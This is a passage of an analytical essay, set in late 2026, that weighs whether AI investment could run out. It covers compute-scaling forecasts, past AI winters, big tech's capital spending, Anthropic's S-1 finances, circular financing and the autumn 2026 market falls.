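Ending the growth in spending would delay the thousandfold gain more than cutting the level of spending. If spending stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly as a result, the gain takes six years longer. Cutting spending by 90 per cent as well adds another three years. In this model, a lack of money prevents the gain only if chips and algorithms also stop improving.

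Each factor is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold for the yearly growth in training computation, and its *Training compute of frontier AI models* found signs of a slowdown around 2018. Computation per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain factor. A thousandfold gain on flat spending takes 6.3 years if efficiency grows only twofold a year, but 2.6 years if it grows tenfold, the highest of the estimates given earlier. At the tenfold rate, the loss of new money would hardly be noticeable.

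Nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain would be enough for AI++ (superintelligence), or even for AI+. For comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, which wrote only rudimentary text.

### Why algorithms would slow down too

In the third row of the table, algorithms keep improving at the same rate when spending stops growing, which is probably too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use computation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that slower growth in computation would force companies to run fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithms harder to find.

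Research is also easy to cut. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI's demand for power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. A company that loses its investors has good reason to keep serving paying customers and cut training and experiments, so research computation could fall by much more than total spending.

AI progress depends on people as well as chips. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued that a crash would break two exponential trends, in investment and in the number of people joining the field. OpenAI's staff has been growing by about 60 per cent a year, and could not keep growing at that rate without new money.

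### Forecasts with less computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computation would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the Jones model described earlier, with experiments as the only research input.

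If E grows at a steady rate, the second equation implies that the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. When A grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than E^λ and progress slows, and when A grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

Whitfill and his colleagues then add two observations. From 2019 to 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's computation for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model both trends can hold only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. It follows that

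growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computation,

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of computation halves, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven.

They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of computation, so differences in ability should come from computation alone. A single slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and for 95 per cent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training computation. This is encouraging, but they tested only two families and inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

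Their forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would succeed at half of one-month tasks in 2033, rather than by 2029 as on the old trend. For 80 per cent reliability on those tasks, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown begins. If the flattening they saw in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and even 50 per cent reliability on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

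OpenAI's projection still has its spending rising, so the forecast is for something much milder than a crash. OpenAI's computation and its time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. If spending stayed flat and only the improvement in chips remained, the same equation implies that growth would be about a third as fast, and time horizons would double about every 21 months. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value and experimental computation growing 1.49-fold a year, the model suggests that algorithms would improve about 1.46-fold a year, close to the 1.5 in the lower rows of the table. Algorithmic progress would take some time to slow to that rate, because researchers would still be working through ideas they already had.

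The model's weakest assumption is that research depends only on chips. Adding human researchers changes little. When computation grows half as fast, time horizons grow about 45 per cent more slowly instead of 50 per cent. Adding AI researchers could change much more, but the model assumes they could not keep progress accelerating without extra chips. METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI, counts against that assumption. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), replied that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company that loses computation can run fewer of them.

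In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected companies short of computation to partly make up for it by investing more in algorithms. They could do this if the shortage came from power or chip supply, but a shortage of money would reduce investment in both computation and algorithms.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated smaller delays using another method. Its researchers estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding, mainly by extrapolating time horizons, and then simulate how quickly companies will reach that level as computation, staff and AI assistance grow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved their median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of the delay came from projecting slower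 growth in computation and staff, and about another year came from counting computation for experiments as an input to research. Most of the rest came from expecting less help from AI. The group also assumes that growth in computation and staff slows further over the course of its simulations.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computation and staff to delay it further unless AI's help with research compensated.

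Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their minds by November 2026 about how much AI was helping. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. If they are right, a loss of funding may come too late to matter, because companies have already installed or ordered much of the computing capacity they will use in 2027. However, the forecast relies heavily on METR's largely redacted study of Anthropic.

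In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue to the group's model as one way of estimating how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. Disappointing revenue would therefore lengthen their forecast both by leaving companies less to spend and by suggesting that AI systems were further from that goal than they had thought.

### Limits that money lifts slowly

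Physical limits could also stop computation from growing while investors are still willing to pay for more. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four such limits would allow by the end of the decade. The table compares each estimate with GPT-4's training run, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
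|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power from sites across the United States | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Supply of chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Unavoidable delays inside the computation | 150,000 to 5 million |

The trend was heading towards a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which fits within the ranges for power, chips and data and is below the limit set by delays. Power would probably run short first and chips second. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, over 200 times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to supply that power to cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips, and thought companies could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. Power therefore mostly limits how quickly a company with enough money can scale up.

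At the time, people worried more about a shortage of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text and that images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind paid for, accepted that good human text may run short before 2030 but argued that developers can use computation to generate new data by training on problems with checkable answers. It found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

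Later figures suggest construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that companies now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The largest known one has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the chip that AI companies mostly used in 2023 and 2024, and Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about ten million H100s running for 300 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is feasible by 2030, though perhaps not at a single site.

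Growth at the recent rate cannot continue much beyond then. *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI chips while it ran, and that this total was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, one run will need every AI chip in the world after about five years, or slightly later if runs also get longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a similar argument by Josh You, who thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's computation, but that further growth "would require an economic transformation". The first row of the table of funding scenarios is therefore unrealistic for the 2030s, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

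Lead times also limit how fast developers can add computing power. *Compute scaling will slow down* estimates that a developer can rent a few million dollars' worth of chips almost at once and buy up to a billion dollars' worth in about six months. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion or more takes two to three. A developer who wanted $300 billion of computation would have to wait four or five years for a new chip factory. Overall, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year.

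Epoch AI argues that this will make investors more cautious. Rather than stake a trillion dollars on unproven returns, they will pay for one step, wait for the results and then decide about the next. Each step takes longer than the last. If OpenAI's stock of computation kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035. This slowdown could happen even if investors kept their faith in AI. The estimate is rough, and the waits could be shorter, because xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days and investors may learn to judge returns before a system is on sale. Growth in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since, but training runs have kept growing on trend.

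Shortages would soften the effect of a small loss of funding. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. When supply is that tight, some of the money spent only pushes up prices. If spending fell by a tenth, prices would probably fall too, so developers would lose less than a tenth of their computation.

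### What happened when funding fell before

Funders have lost patience with AI several times. In 1964, American government agencies asked a committee, ALPAC, to review research on machine translation, on which they had spent about $20 million in ten years. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no prospect of a useful system soon. The agencies stopped nearly all their funding, and American research in the area almost disappeared for more than a decade. But a private company developed Systran, which the US Air Force was using by 1970 and the European Commission bought in 1976, and a Canadian group built a system that began translating weather forecasts in 1977. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers revived the subject in the United States with a new method that learned translation from the Canadian parliament's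 bilingual records.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that it had failed to deliver what researchers had promised. One of his main reasons was the "combinatorial explosion", meaning that methods which worked on toy problems took impossibly long on real ones. The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research continued mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Here the objection that the problem was too hard caused the loss of funding, and people who predict superintelligence should worry about that combination most. The grants had been small by later standards, and in 1983 the government and industry committed £350 million to the Alvey programme for advanced computing, which included AI.

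From 1969, the US Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose. DARPA, the defence research agency that had paid for much of American AI, became less willing to fund open-ended work. In the mid-1970s it let lapse a speech-recognition programme worth about $3 million a year, although one of the programme's systems could recognise about 1,000 words. IBM and Bell Labs kept working on speech, and the statistical methods they developed dominated the field when DARPA returned to it in the 1980s.

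The next boom was larger. In the early 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and often ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the main AI programming language. Around 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with them, and the market for Lisp machines, often estimated at half a billion dollars, collapsed. DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, the year Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy.

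Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers that reasoned by logic, ran from 1982 to 1992 and spent about $400 million. It ended on schedule, so nobody cut its funding, but it missed its most ambitious goals. A smaller project continued the work on logic for about two more years, and the researchers gave their software away. The ministry behind the project had moved on to other methods, and in 1992 it launched the Real World Computing programme, a ten-year successor of comparable size that concentrated on neural networks and massively parallel computers.

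Researchers made some of their most important advances during these lean years. By 1989 a team at Bell Labs had taught a neural network to read handwritten digits, using the training method that became widely known in 1986. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. Each loss of funding held back a particular approach or country for roughly a decade, but none ended the field. Competition helped bring the money back. Britain launched Alvey and DARPA started a billion-dollar computing programme largely because they feared the Fifth Generation project.

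The comparison with today is imperfect. Research in those decades was cheap enough for another country, or one large company, to keep it going, but no other funder could replace what AI companies now spend. However, even a drastic cut would leave researchers with far more money than they had until recently. If Anthropic cut its spending on computation by 90 per cent from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would still be spending about nine times as much a year as it did in 2023.

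The other difference is that progress in hardware now depends more on spending on AI. Computers improved throughout the AI winters because banks, offices and households bought them. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew 32-fold between 1987 and 1997. Chipmakers now design their leading AI chips for AI companies and fund the work from sales to them. A crash could therefore slow the growth in computation per dollar. The table of funding scenarios holds that growth at 1.49 in every row. If computation per dollar stopped growing and algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would take 17 years.

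### A study of 914 companies

Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and gained a new understanding of bubbles", 2026), an article by the Chinese publication Beating, offers a more optimistic reading of this history. Beating compiled 1,742 funding rounds and valuations from seven decades of AI companies, sorted them into 15 technological "narratives" such as expert systems and self-driving cars, and compared each narrative's funding from year to year.

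Funding for single narratives fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 yearly comparisons. Funding for office automation and other business AI peaked at $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year. Computer vision lost 67 per cent of its funding in the two years after its peak, and medical AI lost 75 per cent.

But AI as a whole did much better. Stanford University's AI Index puts global private investment in AI at $145 billion in 2021, $104 billion in 2023 and $345 billion in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models raised about $1 billion in 2022 and $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Beating concludes that capital moves between areas of AI rather than leaving the field, and that the only real exception was the late 1980s, when both money and people left.

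Investors also regained confidence in some technologies. Funding for self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then rose to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Investors had become more selective by then, and Waymo alone raised 68 per cent of the money from 2024 to 2026.

The study is useful, but its evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. Beating used industry rankings, stock exchange listings, lists of failed companies and research reports to pick companies that mattered in each period, so it will have missed many that failed early or never raised money. Only 25 of the companies whose fate it traces had been sold or closed before 2010, so the patterns come mostly from the past fifteen years, when AI as a whole went through one mild downturn.

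Beating also compared total investment rather than following individual investors. The totals would be the same if the people who lost money on self-driving cars had left AI for good and new investors had arrived to fund language models. Beating mainly counts private capital, but the cuts of the 1960s and 1970s fell on government grants, which is probably why it finds one AI winter while historians usually find two.

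The largest doubt is whether funding that leaves one branch of AI could still move to another. In 2021 AI received 35 per cent of American venture capital, spread over many kinds of company. In 2026 it received 83 per cent, and two companies made up nearly half of the total value of the companies in the sample. Chipmakers, data centres and many AI applications now depend on the same few model developers. If investors lost confidence in those developers, the other branches of AI would probably suffer too.

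Beating also checked public promises with a target year. Of the 124 whose outcome it reports, companies, researchers and governments kept 13 on time, 5 late and 17 in part. The other 89 remain unkept, after a median wait of 3.7 times the period promised. The sample is lopsided, since Elon Musk made about a third of all the promises collected and many of them were about self-driving cars. But it suggests that a technology could lose funding even if it would eventually work, because investors who expect results in three years may give up well before year ten.

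### What a crash would leave behind

Past bubbles have left useful infrastructure behind. *Thinking through an AI bubble* cites American railways in the late nineteenth century and fibre-optic cables around 2000. Many of the companies that built them went bankrupt, but others could still use the tracks and cables. However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that data centres and AI chips may suddenly become stranded assets.

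Both could be right, because a stranded asset no longer earns back what its owner paid, but the chips would still work. If a bankrupt company's creditors sold them at a quarter of their price, the buyer would get four times as much computation per dollar, a gain that normally takes chipmakers about three and a half years to achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks such stockpiles mean that the later the decisive advance comes, the more computation will be available to use it, and the faster AI may then improve.

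Chips age much faster than railways, though. At the recent rate of improvement, chips made five years from now will offer more than seven times as much computation per dollar as today's, which by then may not be worth the electricity they use. Buildings and power connections last longer. Better software could also get more work out of existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

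Trained people also usually stay in the field. In each period of Beating's study, between 60 and 83 per cent of the companies that were sold or closed became part of another company. In China, 22 per cent of the founders of language-model companies came from companies in the previous wave of AI, most often in computer vision. So did 29 per cent of the founders of robotics companies, many of them from self-driving car companies. But in a general crash, the usual buyers would be short of money too. That is closer to what happened after 1987, when attendance at the conference fell by three-quarters and a finance company bought what was left of Symbolics for about $535,000.

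Published methods are the most durable, since anyone can pick them up decades later at almost no cost. The training method of 1986 survived the AI winter that followed because it had been published. But the leading companies now keep much of what they know secret. Anthropic, for example, blacked out the most important evidence in METR's study because competitors could have used it to speed up their own research. If such a company failed, its unpublished methods would survive only in its files and in the memories of its former employees.

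## Whether the money is running out

In December 2026, the leading AI developers were still raising record sums and increasing their spending. But people who expected AI companies to run out of money had plenty of evidence to cite. The largest technology companies were spending more than their businesses brought in, at least one supplier of computing power could borrow only at very high interest rates, and AI share prices had fallen sharply in the autumn.

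### Spending more than comes in

Much of the money for AI data centres comes from five American companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet. In the first nine months of 2026 their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, but their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion. According to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), this was the first time in records going back to 2011 that they had spent more than their businesses generated. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over.

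The five companies found some of the extra money by buying back fewer of their own shares. Buybacks fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so there is little left to cut. Some also borrowed heavily. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital expenditure, generated $42.4 billion from its operations and raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt.

Oracle is in a weaker position than the other four. It spent $55.7 billion in the year to May, or 174 per cent of the cash its operations generated, as Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). In June the ratings agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk. Another agency, Moody's, estimated in July that the five companies and CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips, had about $460 billion of direct debt between them, according to The Daily Upside's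 *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Most of the five can manage this debt, which equals about eight months of the five companies' operating cash flow. The debt's growth is more worrying. Morgan Stanley expected companies worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026).

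The gap may also widen. In July, analysts' forecasts implied that the five companies' yearly capital expenditure would rise by $1.57 for every $1 increase in operating cash flow from 2025 to 2027.

### The revenue needed to repay a year's spending

These figures don't show whether the spending will pay off, because a data centre earns its money over several years. A rough calculation shows how much it would have to earn. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were on course to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures from the Financial Times in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (roughly, "Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI"). Suppose that:

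- $500 billion of this buys chips and other equipment that last five years
- $240 billion buys buildings and power connections that last 20 years
- investors want a return of 10 per cent a year
- running costs, such as electricity and staff, take 40 per cent of revenue.

If an asset costs C and lasts n years, and its owner wants a yearly return of r, then it has to bring in

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

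each year after running costs. This covers both depreciation, the loss of the asset's value as it ages, and the return. It comes to $132 billion a year for the equipment and $28 billion for the buildings, or $160 billion in total. Since only 60 per cent of revenue is left after running costs, customers would have to pay about $267 billion a year (160 / 0.6). They would have to keep paying it for five years, on top of whatever they pay for the use of older data centres.

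The result depends most on how long the chips remain useful.

| Useful life of chips | Yearly return | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 10% | $203 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $267 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | $312 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $382 billion |

At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. According to Reuters' sources, cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that month that its own had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already put the figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), so one of the two reports is probably wrong or uses a different definition. On the lower figure, the two companies' combined revenue was $131 billion a year, about half of what it would take to repay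 one year of the four technology companies' capital expenditure. If those four spent $740 billion every year, after five years they would need about $1.3 trillion a year from customers.

This comparison is too harsh in one way, because the four companies also sell computing power to thousands of other customers and use their data centres for advertising and search. Sales at Amazon's cloud business, for example, rose 39 per cent to $46 billion in the third quarter. Some of the capital expenditure also has nothing to do with AI. But the comparison is too generous in another way, because Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay staff and other costs out of their revenue, so only part of it reaches the owners of the data centres.

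### Anthropic's two losses

Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of this computing power, so the technology companies' investment depends partly on whether the two developers can pay for it. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results in November. News reports gave two very different but correct figures for its losses in the first nine months of the year, a net loss of about $104 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

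The operating loss is the cost of running the business minus what customers paid. The net loss also includes changes in the value of what Anthropic owes its investors. Many of them had bought convertible notes, which are loans that the company repays in shares instead of cash. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each, and an investor lends it $100 million in return for ten million shares later. If the share price rises to $50, the company owes the investor shares worth $500 million. American accounting rules require it to record the extra $400 million as a loss, although it hasn't paid anything.

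Boran's *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* explains that Anthropic's valuation rose so fast in 2026 that such changes came to $94.3 billion. Together with the operating loss, they account for nearly $96 billion of the net loss. Reporters have not explained the other $8 billion or so, most of which arose in the first half of the year. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) with later results from its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

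| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $42.0 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | $104.0 billion |

The operating loss is the better guide to whether Anthropic is running out of money, since the changes in value used no cash and will stop once the notes convert into shares. By this measure its finances have improved a great deal. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term contracts. At the end of June it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments out of the $141.1 billion it had raised. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses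 this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most.

OpenAI's position looks worse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, puts its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, apparently for 2025. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. These figures are less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI had not published audited accounts, but they suggest that OpenAI depends much more on new money from investors.

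### Bills for years ahead

Anthropic's future bills are a bigger concern than its past losses. It has promised to pay about $900.9 billion under long-term contracts and leases, mostly for computation. About half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of September 2026.

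If Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year and about $450 billion in total by the end of 2030, its payments will average nearly $120 billion a year from October 2027. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent about 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on computation and infrastructure. To keep to that share, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times its rate in October.

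Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that from 2027 it can cancel a lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. But it has to pay for other contracts whether or not it uses the capacity, and a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. If its revenue stopped growing, its fixed bills could turn a small operating loss into a very large one within two or three years.

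### Money that goes round in a circle

Anthropic's suppliers are also among its investors. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reported that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in convertible debt, and that Anthropic is a major customer for Amazon's cloud services and chips. OpenAI paid nearly half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, a part-owner of OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments for a data centre campus in Ohio that developers are building for OpenAI, a customer of Nvidia's.

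Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of its customer, all for $3 billion. If the AI company succeeds, this is an excellent deal. But investors who look only at the sales may think demand for chips is stronger than it is, since nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. And if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer.

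The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has tried to measure how common such arrangements are. It found that nearly 29 per cent of AI firms' investment deals are in other AI firms, and that more than half of the investment AI firms receive comes from other AI firms. The Financial Times columnist Katie Martin cites these figures in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* and warns that circular financing can become a "circular firing squad" in a crisis.

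Rising valuations also increase suppliers' reported profits. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its accounts, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse such gains, but neither would change how much cash Amazon has to spend on data centres.

Anthropic, however, could have covered its bills for computation and infrastructure without its suppliers' money. Those bills came to about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, when its customers paid it $33.2 billion. Some of these customers are young companies that rely on investors themselves, and Anthropic warned that they might spend less if they could no longer raise money. It has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from them. If the share is large, a crash that ended the circular investment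 would also remove some of the demand that appears independent of it.

### The autumn of 2026

Investors' doubts grew through the autumn. In September, Amodei's call to slow AI development set off a worldwide fall in AI and chip shares, though chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Borrowing also became more expensive during the year. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term US government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002.

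The larger fall began in October. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value that month, according to *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026). The combined value of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet fell by nearly $900 billion when they published their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent, partly because growth in its search business had slowed.

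In the midterm elections on 3 November, several states asked voters whether to delay or restrict the building of data centres, and voters almost always favoured restrictions, Martin reported. Shares rose at first, because the elections had produced a clear result. But on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, fell 5 per cent, its largest fall in 19 months. The memory-chip maker Micron lost 17 per cent of its value that day. Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, noted that companies could move some projects to friendlier states, but that finding new sites, power and permits would take time and raise costs. The votes are therefore more likely to delay new computing capacity than to prevent it, but delays are expensive for developers who have already borrowed money to build.

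Specialised cloud firms suffered most. They buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them to companies such as OpenAI. CoreWeave, the best-known, lost 70 per cent of its market value between its peak in May and 5 November. Minevich reports that in October investors could earn more than 16 per cent a year by buying its bonds due in 2031, a yield that normally indicates serious doubt that a company can repay its debts. He also cites a Reuters report that put the chance of a default within five years at nearly 63 per cent. By late November the bonds were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*.

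CoreWeave's difficulty was the cost of borrowing, not a lack of customers. *CoreWeave Beats* (Remsburg, 2026) reported that the company had $132.5 billion of orders waiting when it published its third-quarter results in November. By the formula above, chips that last five years have to bring in about 24 cents a year for every dollar they cost if their owner borrows at 6 per cent, and about 31 cents at 16 per cent. A firm could therefore fail even if all its chips were in use, because rivals with cheaper loans could charge less.

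Nvidia added to the uncertainty. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, when its shares were already falling from their early October record. They rose sharply when he returned on 23 November, but two days later S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating. Interest rates on the debt of other AI companies, including Oracle, kept rising.

In the middle of this, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It priced them at $83 on 18 November, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market flotation on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of this. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares directly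 from Anthropic at the same price, and Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales after costs. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when the wider market fell sharply.

Circular financing played a part in the flotation too. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC were also buyers, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google's purchase was not wholly new money, because it fulfilled part of an earlier promise. But the seven companies provided only about a quarter of the total, and public investors paid for the rest in one of the worst months of the year for AI shares. Those investors had become more careful, though. In early October some prospective buyers had thought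 Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, but the offer price implied $1.5 trillion.

### Four meanings of "running out"

People use the phrase "the money is running out" for four different events. Most of those events had not happened by early December 2026, though what happened in the autumn makes it easy to say otherwise.

**Share prices have fallen several times.** A company doesn't lose cash when its shares fall, but it must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount from new shares. Falling prices may also put pressure on managers to cut spending, but this hasn't worked so far. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all raised their spending forecasts during 2026.

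No major supplier to AI developers had failed, but CoreWeave's bond prices show that lenders thought it was quite likely to. The failure of a cloud firm would hurt its lenders and could make it harder for other firms to borrow, though AI developers might be able to keep using its chips under a new owner.

**Spending at the leading developers stops growing.** This had not happened either. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on computation and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Its contracts also make a levelling-off unlikely soon, because it has promised to pay $70.7 billion within a year, while its spending in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of about $40 billion. An end to spending growth is the event that matters most for forecasts of superintelligence, because it would slow the growth of computation even if no company went bankrupt.

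Nobody had stopped training the most capable models for lack of money. The pauses of 2026 were temporary responses to safety incidents. A loss of funding could end frontier training only if it lasted and affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their rivals in other countries.

One of these events can lead to the next. A fall in share prices makes it harder for suppliers to raise money, a shortage of suppliers makes computation more expensive, and higher prices use up developers' cash. But Anthropic has large reserves. Its cash at the end of June and the proceeds of its flotation come to about $236 billion, more than half of what it has promised to pay by the end of 2030. OpenAI is more exposed because its losses are larger and it was still looking for new investors in the autumn. If OpenAI ran short of money while Anthropic and Google did not, frontier training would continue at fewer companies.

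### Whether revenue can grow fast enough

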